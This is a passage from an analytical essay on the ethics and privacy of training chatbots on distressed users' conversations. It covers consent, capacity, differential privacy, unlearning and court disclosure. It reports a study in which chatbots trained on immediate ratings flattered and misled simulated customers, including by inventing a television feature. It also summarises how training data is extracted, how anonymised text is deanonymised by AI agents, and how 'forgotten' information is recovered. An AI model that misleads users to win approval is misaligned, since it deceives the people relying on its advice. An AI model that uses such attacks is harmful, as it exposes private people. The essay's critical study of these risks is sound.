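If people rate replies too soon, a developer could ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. When the chatbots learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' choices got worse. One chatbot claimed that televisions had a feature that none of them had, which could raise a customer's hopes but not improve the purchase. When the simulated judge saw the likely outcome before rating the advice, both satisfaction and results improved.

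Simulating how one reply will affect Ruth, who is grieving, over the next month is much harder than simulating whether a television has the right screen. Developers could instead ask her later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that immediate ratings may not capture how people's judgements change, and calls for methods that do. Ruth might well judge the reply more accurately once she is sleeping again. But someone who still believes a delusion would probably still approve of the chatbot that confirmed it, and the people who fared worst would be the least likely to answer.

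Companies might also choose the wrong outcome. Han and colleagues picked hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Continued use is a long-term measure of satisfaction for a business, but Ruth might return every night because she is getting worse, or stop because she has started talking to her sister. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who optimise for the long term must specify whose welfare they mean, over what period and by whose values. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction meets only part of that requirement.

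### Leaving distressed users out

A company could also remove flagged conversations from its preference data, so that it doesn't use ratings given in distress to reward replies. This would remove the most direct route to the harm that Williams and colleagues simulated. It would also respect users who rated a reply without knowing that the rating might override their refusal to let the company train on the chat.

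But classifiers can miss distress that users express indirectly, so Ruth's rating might stay in the data. Even if every distressed user's rating were removed, the reward model would still have to score replies to distressed users, and it would generalise from everyone else's ratings. People in general seem to prefer agreement, so the bias towards it could remain.

Distressed users would also lose something if developers left their feedback out of training. Their thumbs-downs are often the only record that a chatbot lectured them, misread a joke as an emergency or ended the conversation when they most wanted it to continue. Without those ratings, feedback from people who are well would determine how the chatbot speaks to distressed users.

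A company could avoid much of that loss by using these ratings to choose conversations for review rather than as rewards in training. A clinician would read the replies Ruth had rated, including some she liked, and write the answer the chatbot should learn from. Her ratings would no longer train the chatbot to please her, but the clinician, a stranger, would have to read everything she wrote that night.

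## Can private details leak out, and can they be removed?

A company can vet the clinician who reads Ruth's conversation, but it has less control over two other ways her words could reach people she never meant to tell. A model trained on the conversation might repeat her words to a stranger, or someone might obtain the stored conversation. The model would probably reveal only fragments mixed with invented details, while the stored conversation contains everything she wrote, in order, and is often linked to her account. Courts have already seen people's stored conversations, but the evidence about leaks from models comes mostly from experiments.

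### What a model can store

Extraction happens when a model reproduces a passage it has memorised, meaning one stored in its parameters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes the two because people can't extract everything a model has memorised. A failed attempt to extract a passage therefore doesn't prove that the passage is absent from the model.

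Researchers usually count text as extracted from training data only if it matches at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 37 English words. A shorter match may be a coincidence, and a chatbot that repeats text from its prompt has only copied it. This standard helps prevent false claims of extraction, but it doesn't measure harm. Ruth's message at 2.40 in the morning has 28 words, so even a complete copy would probably be too short to count, though her sister might recognise it at once.

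Models are more likely to memorise text when it recurs in their training data and when they are large, according to earlier studies cited in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Conversations are especially prone to repetition. A developer may turn one conversation into a separate training example for each reply, so details from the beginning recur in every later example. Details also recur when a user comes back each night to talk about the same loss.

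A model has little chance to learn a detail that appears only once in its training data. But if it reproduces an unusual detail, it has probably memorized it, because ordinary patterns of language don't help it predict such details. Unusual details are also the most likely to identify someone.

### What researchers have recovered

When developers fine-tune a chatbot on conversations, they usually train it to predict the replies, not the user's messages. The user's words then affect the parameters only indirectly, but the model learns to write any detail that a reply repeats. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) built their experiment around this repetition in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. It also matters in therapy, because therapists often repeat a client's words to show that they have understood. If the ideal reply to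 Ruth mentioned her mother's death and her fears about her sister, the model would train directly on both.

Furukawa and Oprea took medical and legal questions from Reddit, added exchanges containing invented personal details, and fine-tuned a small model on the result. They simulated an attacker who knew only a person's name but could see the probability the model gave each token. With 50 guesses per person, the attacker found the right city about 16% of the time in the medical data, the right email address 16% of the time and the right date of birth 0.2% of the time. Some of the correct email guesses may not be leaks, since email addresses often contain a name. Knowing a little about the person's circumstances could make the attack much more successful.

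Zhang and colleagues tried to extract training data from bots that handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. They had no prior information about the data at first, and ranked the details they extracted, such as names, by how likely they were to be real. At best, 67% of the top-ranked single details matched the training data. For complete records, the best figure was 26%. When they supplied part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and just over 70%.

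In the study closest to mental health care, the attacker also already knows something about the patient. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a model on about 378,000 family-medicine notes with the identifying details left in. They then gave it the details on an appointment reminder: the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the location. In 95.9% of its outputs, the model reproduced at least one 30-token stretch of that patient's notes.

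The table shows how well its outputs distinguished patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Diagnosis | Attacker knows name and public facts | Attacker knows appointment details |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The appointment details barely helped with depression, perhaps because depression appeared in about three-quarters of the model's outputs. They helped much more with bipolar disorder. To check that the model wasn't relying only on age and sex, Ronaghi and colleagues compared these patients with similar ones whose notes weren't used in training. Across six sensitive diagnoses, the average score was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data.

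This experiment shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure the risk from ChatGPT. The researchers chose patients with sensitive diagnoses, left their names in, and tested the model before any training as a chatbot. More than a third of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Still, a relative or an employer's billing clerk might know everything the attacker in the experiment knew.

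The risk of memorisation also depends on the kind of training. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a code-completion model was unlikely to memorise data used only to train its reward model. The risk was higher when the model learned directly from the preference data. These results may not carry over to chatbots trained on conversations. If they do, Ruth's words would be less exposed if her rated conversation were used only to train a reward model than if the chatbot were fine-tuned on it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that passages memorised during fine-tuning often remain after RLHF, so later training may not remove them.

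### Why removing names isn't enough

Suppose Ruth had gone on to write the following, and software had then removed the names and dates:

> NAME and I are twins. We ran the bakery by the station until the fire. Mum was the school crossing lady for thirty years, and half the town came to her funeral. Everyone thinks the wiring caused the fire, but I left the oven on.

Anyone from the town would know that Ruth wrote this and learn something she may have told nobody else. A stranger could search for news reports about a fire at a bakery owned by twins. The passage also identifies her sister, who never agreed to any company's terms.

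Lim and Kim (2026) argue in *Anonpsy* that psychiatric histories identify people through life events like these as well as through names. Their software turns a history into a map of symptoms, treatments and events, changes the identifying circumstances, and writes a new history that keeps the timing and the diagnosis. Five psychiatrists compared its versions of ten cases with versions that a language model had rewritten without a map. They rated the risk of recognition from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly identify the patient. The average was 1.5 for Anonpsy and 2.8 for the ordinary rewriting.

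The cases came from a textbook and nobody tried to identify a real patient, so the ratings are only a rough guide. This method also makes a conversation less useful for training. If the software replaced the bakery, the fire and Ruth's way of describing them, the result would be closer to the simulated conversations that developers can already write without her.

Language models have also made it cheaper to identify people from text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed names and links from profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, then gave the profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person 25 times, at $1–4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their profiles to their real identities, so they were easier to find than most. The agent also appeared to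 identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in that collection and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. To measure success more reliably, they created 822 interviews based on public facts about real people. The best systems identified nearly half. Some models could identify 15–28% without searching the web, using information learned in training.

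Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one system had already identified the participant. Masking names and similar details changed only 0.42% of the characters in the text, and at least one system still identified 85.3% of the participants. Replacing revealing facts with false ones worked better, cutting the average identification rate from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

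These people had public careers that a search engine could find. Someone like Ruth may be harder for a stranger to trace, but her neighbours could recognise her without one. A mistaken identification could also harm someone else by attributing Ruth's suicidal thoughts to them.

### Limiting one person's influence

Differential privacy doesn't depend on finding every revealing detail. It limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues describe the aim, in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), as keeping each person "hidden in the crowd". In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

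*P*(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(*M*(*D*′) in *S*)

*M* is the training procedure, which is partly random. *D* is the training data with Ruth's contribution, and *D*′ is the same data without it. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal she left the oven on. The rule also holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. Practical versions usually add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

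When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without Ruth's data had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing her secret, adding her data could raise that to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. When ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out an almost certain disclosure. The real risk may be much lower than this worst case, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it is.

Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each training example can change the parameters, then adding random noise to the combined change. The guarantee covers only what they treat as one unit. If the unit is a single message, someone who sends hundreds gets far less protection, because the factors multiply. Suppose ε is 0.1 for each message:

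| Messages from one person | Combined ε | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 20 | About 485 million |

A developer can instead treat everything one user wrote as the unit to protect. That means limiting how much each user contributes or adding more noise. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover what Ruth's sister told the chatbot about Ruth from another account.

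The noise makes models less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about AI topics that were new to it. An automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at the stricter setting it had learned nothing measurable about these topics. Even at that setting, the privacy guarantee was weak, and it protected passages of 512 tokens rather than whole people.

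Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. With stricter settings, even the highest frequencies they tested weren't enough. This is a problem for crisis conversations, which are only a tiny share of a general chatbot's messages. A model could still learn a warning sign that thousands of people express in similar ways. It would struggle to learn a private code like the one an Ash user made up, because a guarantee that protects each person is meant to stop the model from learning something only that person wrote. Unusual messages like these are the hardest to learn from privately, and they are also the ones that invented examples are most likely to miss.

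### Deleting a conversation but not its effect

If Ruth deletes her conversation, the company can erase it from its active systems and later from its backups, although it may keep copies that staff have reviewed. Deleting the conversation doesn't change a model already trained on it. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data. Training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), so no company is likely to do this for one user, though a regulator may sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. Retraining a small classifier is much cheaper, which is one reason to confine sensitive data to such models.

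Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the model from scratch. One method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted passage while still doing well on everything else. The model may then stop repeating the passage when asked directly, but still reveal it in other ways. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing the question, translating it or adding instructions to get round the model's restrictions. Pan and Wang (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* that continuing the conversation often brought such information back. Stronger unlearning seemed to resist this better, but often it only made the model's behaviour rigid.

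Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that common tests check subjects far from the deleted material and can miss damage to closely related knowledge. A developer who removed Ruth's conversation might weaken the model's understanding of grief or guilt, and a general knowledge test probably wouldn't show the loss.

To make a model unlearn a passage, a company generally needs to know what the passage was. If the company has erased the conversation, or separated it from Ruth's account to protect her, it may be unable to find the text she wants removed. If the chatbot keeps notes about users, the information also exists outside the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of a model can't establish that information has gone from such outside stores, or that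 it will stay gone after later updates.

A company can honestly promise to delete a log and leave it out of future training, but it can't yet reliably promise to remove one person's conversation from a large model already trained on it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes current methods as immature and lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems.

### When someone else gets the log

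Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job at the American hospital company AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She used the therapy app Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, to tell a therapist about her worries over money and finding work. Two years later, AdventHealth produced a transcript of every word she had typed to her therapist, as Proof News reported in *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*.

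Kamrass sued AdventHealth for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers then got a court order for her Talkspace records, including the messages. The therapist told Proof News she was shocked by how much they contained. A judge ruled for AdventHealth because Kamrass hadn't supported her claim well enough. The article doesn't show that the messages decided the case.

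The lawyers in this case needed only the stored record, and no model leaked anything. De-identifying a separate copy for training wouldn't have helped Kamrass, because the court order covered the original. Talkspace might have kept her messages as health records even if it had never planned to build a chatbot, but a company that sees old transcripts as valuable training data has an extra reason to keep them.

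TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued four social media companies, alleging that their platforms contributed to his addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant when talking about a possible settlement. The teenager's side said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

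The true number of cases is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public, but it still seems small compared with the number of people who use chatbots. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments and police data from just over 80 accounts, though this was more than four times as many as a year earlier. Police can also find conversations by searching someone's phone, so a company's rules on storage don't cover every copy.

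Other chats have become public without a court order. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), by Mireshghallah and Li, cites reports that Google had indexed ChatGPT conversations and some 370,000 Grok conversations. Users had created links to share these chats, probably without expecting strangers to find them through a search engine.

### Does fear of exposure keep people silent?

If people like Ruth expected their words to reach a court or a stranger, some might leave out their most dangerous thoughts or not ask for help at all, which could harm them more than the leak they feared. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality already makes users censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses of chatbots, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people in crisis do this.

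The limited evidence suggests that many people disclose a great deal because they don't expect exposure. A lawyer for the teenager in the social media case said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist, without realising that those things could end up in an expert's report for the other side. People may disclose less as more of them hear about such cases.

Some companies leave people who worry about privacy with little choice. In its policy, Talkspace tells anyone who is uncomfortable with how it uses information, "please do not use the Services". People who follow that advice may find another therapist or go without one. Researchers could test whether knowing how a service stores and uses messages changes what people disclose, by explaining this clearly to some volunteers and comparing their disclosures with those of others. They would also need to count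 the people who decided not to start, because those people don't appear in a company's logs.

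## Can a person in distress consent to this use?

Volunteers in an experiment like that would learn how the service uses their messages before deciding whether to take part. Most people who open a chatbot in the middle of the night know much less, and some may be too unwell to weigh what they do know. Informed consent requires the company to disclose its plans, and the user to understand them, have the capacity to decide and be free to refuse.

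Suppose Ruth opened her account a year ago to plan a holiday and left the training setting on. Nobody would have doubted her capacity to consent that day. But her mother was still alive, and Ruth couldn't have imagined the conversation about grief that the setting would later cover. A user who accepts an account-level setting makes one decision for all her later conversations, usually while thinking about something else.

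### What the company tells her

To consent, Ruth would need to know who may read her words, what could override a refusal, and that training is hard to undo. Companies publish much of this information, but Christakis found it scattered across several documents, in language most users will never work through while deciding what to type. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King's team called the companies' use of "may" ambiguous, because a company that doesn't rule out training on chats is in fact training on them.

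A notice inside the chat can get more attention. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people saw a privacy panel while they used a chatbot. Seven participants said the study and the panel had made them think more about privacy and be more careful about what they typed. That is good for someone summarising emails, but if Ruth saw the panel and deleted the sentence about her sister, the chatbot would lose its only sign that she was in danger.

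### What users understand

*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76% of users lack a basic understanding of the privacy risks, but the study had only 41 participants, mostly students, staff and alumni from university computer science circles. The 76% in the abstract seems to match the share of participants who took at most one step to protect their privacy when using chatbots. If so, it measures behaviour more than knowledge. In the same survey, 95% recognised at least one of three privacy risks.

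Two larger British surveys included direct questions about training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people who used chatbots at least weekly. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people who used them at least monthly.

| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
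|---|---|---|
| Knew that companies could train on chats | 35.8% | 75.8% |
| Knew that users could refuse | 14.1% | 28.9% |
| Had refused | Not asked | 7.1% |

The two surveys found different levels of awareness that conversations can be used to train AI models, perhaps because Malki and colleagues first defined training for participants. In both surveys, far fewer people knew that they could refuse.

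Malki and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up of a settings screen and asked what turning off training would do. Just over half (54%) answered correctly that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them. These users might leave training on because they believe they can undo it later.

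In the same survey, however, 73.9% of respondents were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all about training, so many people might agree to it even if they understood it. But the question was about chat histories in general. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and their concern about how it was handled depended partly on whether users had consented.

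People who use chatbots for their mental health don't seem better informed. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 such people in the United States. Seventeen had only vague ideas about what happened to their data, and 13 never read privacy policies. Seven believed HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, protected what they told the chatbot, which it generally doesn't. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed the ChatGPT terms she had accepted contained something similar. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a survey of 267 American chatbot users, who also seldom read privacy policies.

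When people don't read the terms, the default largely decides who counts as consenting. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of consent to the reuse of health records. In one Australian study of linking children's vaccination and hospital records, 21% of parents agreed when they had to opt in, while 95.6% counted as agreeing when they had to object to be left out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default decided whether about three parents in four counted as agreeing. A low opt-out rate therefore gives a chatbot company little evidence that the remaining users agree.

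### Does distress take away the ability to decide?

Clinicians usually judge capacity by whether a person can understand information, appreciate what it means for them, reason about the options and express a choice. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is an interview that scores each of these four abilities for a particular treatment decision. It takes 20–25 minutes, according to the literature review *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*.

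*The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) used the interview with 60 people in French hospitals who had depression without psychotic symptoms. Of these, 33 had attempted suicide at some point in their lives.

| Ability | Highest score | Score counted as adequate | Patients below it | Median, no past attempt | Median, past attempt |
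|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | 5 | 60% | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Appreciation | 4 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 6 | 53% | 7 | 4 |
| Expressing a choice | 2 | None set | – | 2 | 1 |

Patients who had attempted suicide were also more severely depressed. After adjustment for severity, they still scored lower on appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice, but the difference in understanding was no longer clear.

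These numbers are a reason for caution about people like Ruth, but they don't show that most suicidal people lack capacity. The study was small, all the patients were in hospital, and it treated a suicide attempt years earlier the same as a recent one. The percentages also depend on the cutoff the researchers chose, and *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that the MacCAT-T's manual doesn't set a definite cutoff. All 60 patients gave written informed consent to the study, so the researchers evidently thought that someone could struggle with a treatment decision and still consent to an interview.

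Other studies also suggest that capacity depends on the decision. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviews the evidence. In one study, 31% of 67 hospital patients with depression lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. But 26 women with depression who were living at home scored an average of 23.3 out of 26 for understanding and 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation when researchers asked them about joining a study. Twenty hospital patients with more severe depression also tended to score in the highest range, whether the proposed study was risky or not.

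Depression seems to damage appreciation more often than it damages the other abilities, and the damage is hard to detect from outside. Hindmarch and colleagues also discuss the bioethicist Carl Elliott's argument that a depressed person may appreciate a risk and not care about it. If Ruth thinks her sister would be better off without her, she may not mind a stranger reading her messages, because she doesn't picture herself being there to be embarrassed. She could answer questions about the privacy policy correctly, but her consent might still express her illness rather than her own values, and she might answer differently in a month.

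Psychosis impairs capacity more often, but far from always. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 48% of people with schizophrenia had capacity, with individual studies ranging from 26% to 67%. Many of these people were in hospital. Among outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, more than 70% understood their treatment options, according to *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*. Capacity tends to return as symptoms ease, and simplifying the information helps.

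Another review in the same collection found that 45% of psychiatric patients and 34% of people being treated for physical illness lacked capacity, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A company that barred psychiatric patients from consenting but let physically ill people consent with a click would have trouble justifying the distinction.

None of these studies asked anyone about AI training, and none tested people at home in the middle of a crisis. But they suggest that some distressed users could decide about it and others couldn't. A suicide classifier can't tell them apart because it detects signs of danger, not the ability to weigh a decision. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a general consensus that riskier research calls for more capacity, so Ruth might be well enough to agree to one use of her message but not to a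 riskier one.

It would also be disrespectful to assume that distress removes the capacity to consent. Most legal systems presume that adults can decide for themselves unless there is evidence otherwise. If a company treated every user flagged for distress as unable to consent, it would override the wishes of those who wanted to help. Five of the 21 people in the American interviews shared freely in part because they hoped their data would do some good. One said, "I don't want other people to go through everything that I've gone through."

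Doubt about someone's capacity is therefore a better reason to ask her later than to decide for her. But if Ruth says no while she is very unwell, the company can respect that with almost no harm to her, and she can always change her mind.

### Can she say no?

Ruth can refuse training and keep talking with most chatbots, but the interviews show why she might still feel pressure to agree. Ten of the 21 people described professional care as unaffordable or otherwise out of reach. One was a student with a part-time job who needed a counsellor and couldn't pay for one. Another, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends and few therapists nearby. Seven people recognised that sharing might harm them but felt that relief now mattered more, and five thought trying to protect themselves was pointless.

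Someone with nowhere else to go can still consent freely, just as a patient can freely agree to the only available treatment. Whether her consent to training is voluntary depends on whether she can refuse it and still get help, and whether she believes her refusal will count. One woman in the interviews had turned training off in the settings but still wasn't sure that OpenAI was honest about it.

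Some crisis lines don't let people get help without also agreeing to research. *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide* studied conversations from Open Up, a text service for young people in Hong Kong. Users agreed to research by accepting the privacy policy before the service began, while counsellors, who weren't in crisis, were asked more explicitly, through consent forms they signed. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* explains that people who chat with 113, a Dutch suicide prevention service, approve research use by doing so, under its terms and conditions. Crisis Text Line also requires texters to accept its policy. All three arrangements cover research, which many callers might support. But a person who needs to talk tonight can't negotiate the terms, and her decision to keep typing mainly shows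 that she wants help.

A person's decision to continue a conversation is weak evidence of consent. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas whose therapist wanted to try an AI note-taking tool. Quinn asked for time to research it first, but halfway through the session she realised that the therapist was recording anyway. She froze, then kept talking. She started to feel sick about it only after she left, and she later found another therapist. The article doesn't suggest that anyone trained a model on the recording, but a log of the session would have shown a client who carried on without objecting.

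### Users who may be children

Researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement (assent). A chatbot company may know a user's age only from the birth date they typed in, and an anonymous crisis line may not have a birth date at all.

Asking a parent for consent can also reveal something the child has kept private. Dekel, Marchant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Young People*, surveyed 1,765 people aged 16–24 in the UK. Four in five were 16 or 17, and 82% had harmed themselves at some point. Of those who had, about 40% hadn't sought help afterwards from any source the survey listed, including friends and family. If a company asked such a teenager's parents for permission to use a conversation about self-harm, they might learn of the self-harm from the request.

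About 68% of respondents strongly agreed that mental health data should be used to understand mental illness better, and 77% strongly agreed that they should have a right to opt out. But about 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to seek mental health care from the NHS, Britain's public health service, if they knew it would share their data with researchers. A chatbot company might put off more people than the NHS would. The respondents came from social media and a register of people willing to take part in self-harm research, so the real figures could be higher or lower. The results are also weak evidence of how a 13-year-old would answer.

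A company that can't establish a user's age can't know whose permission it needs. It could leave out crisis conversations from anyone who may be under 18, but its models would then learn less about how teenagers talk when they are in danger. It could also let young people decide once they are adults, though it would have to keep some very private conversations for years before asking.

### When to ask

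A company could ask for consent at different times and for narrower or wider purposes. Broad consent is a single permission for many future uses of a certain kind. With dynamic consent, the company asks the user again as its plans change, and she can revise her choices.

| Form of consent | What it solves | Whom it misses | Could asking do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, at sign-up | The user is more likely to be well | People who sign up during a crisis or can't foresee one | Rarely, unless the request stands between someone and urgent help |
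| Broad | The company needn't ask again for each new model | People who would allow a classifier but not a chatbot | Not at first, but a later use may feel like a betrayal |
| Dynamic | Choices can follow changes in the user's health and the company's plans | People who ignore the requests or close their accounts | Repeated requests may keep reminding her of the illness |
| During the crisis | The user knows which conversation the company wants | People too unwell to weigh the request | Yes, it may interrupt help or make her stop talking |
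| After recovery | The user can judge what she said when she is well | Anonymous users, people who don't recover and people who have died | It may bring the crisis back or reveal it to someone else |

Asking for consent during the crisis is the hardest to justify, because training can wait. Medical researchers sometimes can't wait, because they are testing a treatment for people who are ill now. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a trial in patients who had severe depression with psychosis. Either an independent clinician or a structured interview established whether they could consent. Those who couldn't were allowed to join the first phase if they agreed to it and a surrogate decision-maker gave informed consent. To enter the second phase, which assigned treatments at random, patients had to be well enough to consent for themselves.

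A chatbot company could use the second step without the first. Ruth gains nothing if the company trains on her words tonight instead of in three months, so it has no reason to find someone to consent on her behalf. It could set the conversation aside and ask her later.

Asking later also creates problems. The company has to keep the conversation in the meantime, and a court might order the company to hand it over. The company would also have to guess when she had recovered. An email that mentioned "your conversation on 14 March" could make her relive that night, and her sister might see it on a shared tablet. Asking all users a general question about sensitive conversations would reveal less, but each user would have to remember what they had said or reread it.

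Some people can't be asked for consent later. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* could not get specific consent from the people it studied, because they contact Lifeline, a crisis service, anonymously. Lifeline instead tells people that it may use their data for research. People who die by suicide can't be asked later either, and developers may most want to learn from their conversations. People could consent in advance to this use of their conversations if they die, but few would think to do so while they are well.

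No single form of consent works for everyone, but combining several could help. A user could make a provisional choice at sign-up, with crisis conversations as a separate item that is off by default. The company would ask her again after a crisis and would not count anything she typed in between as an answer.

### Who would say yes?

Health researchers often object that if they have to ask for consent, the people who agree will differ from those who don't. De Man and colleagues found that in studies that required people to opt in, those who agreed were more likely to be men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. A model trained only on these volunteers might do worse with people who are poor, or who describe their distress in ways that educated people don't.

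But asking for consent doesn't necessarily produce a small sample. Across the opt-in studies in the review, 84% of people agreed on average, although the methods varied too much for this figure to predict how many chatbot users would agree. People are also fairly willing to share mental health data when they trust the recipient. *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing* surveyed 2,187 NHS users and found that 89.7% were willing to share such data for research. After adjusting for satisfaction with the NHS, people who had experienced mental illness were more willing than those who hadn't.

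People's willingness to share their health data has conditions. In *Views on sharing mental health data for research purposes*, people with mental illness spoke of helping others like them, but feared that insurers and others might use the data to discriminate against them. In focus groups for *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, patients with mental illness set stricter conditions for accepting an opt-out system than patients with physical illness did. Removing names doesn't satisfy everyone either. *Giving something back*, a review of British and Irish studies, cites three surveys in which between 49% and 84% of people accepted the use of de-identified records without consent. These studies all concern health research, and fewer people would probably agree to let a company use their data to improve a product it sells.

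A company that relied on volunteers might hear least from users who never see a clinician. Among the young people in Dekel and colleagues' survey who had harmed themselves and then contacted health services, 34% were "extremely likely" to share mental health data for research, compared with 22% of those who hadn't. People who confide only in a chatbot may be more like the second group.

This is a real loss, but it matters less for training than for measuring how common something is. A skewed sample would distort an estimate of how many users are suicidal, whereas a model needs enough varied examples, and clinicians can write some of the missing ones. A large chatbot company should be able to get enough. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and only 1% of them later agreed, that would still be 15,000 people a week. A crisis line has far fewer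 conversations and often can't contact its users afterward, so it may have to choose between a small, skewed sample and none, unless an ethics review board waives consent.

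## What protections does research ethics give vulnerable people?

An American university that wanted crisis line transcripts with callers' names would normally need the callers' consent or a waiver from an ethics review board. A chatbot company that wants to train on Ruth's message usually needs neither. Whether American research rules apply depends mostly on who does the work, who pays for it and whether names remain in the text. The writer's vulnerability at the time comes up late in the process, if at all.

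### The Belmont principles

The American rules grew out of abuses. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers watched the disease progress in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. Congress created a national commission on research ethics in 1974, and the commission published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The full text is on the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Read the Belmont Report*.

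Respect for persons means letting people who can decide make their own choices, and protecting people whose ability to decide is reduced. The commission said that any judgement that someone lacks autonomy should be re-examined periodically and will vary with the situation. This supports asking Ruth again once she is getting sleep. The commission also wanted researchers to honour a refusal even from someone who can't consent, unless the study offers a therapy that person can't get elsewhere. Ruth gets no therapy from training, so the company would break this rule if it let a suicide flag cancel her opt-out.

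Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits, and minimizing possible harms. Reviewers should ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. For crisis conversations, that means asking whether conversations written by clinicians would work as well as real ones. No developer appears to have published that comparison, so a reviewer who followed the Belmont Report would have good reason to request it.

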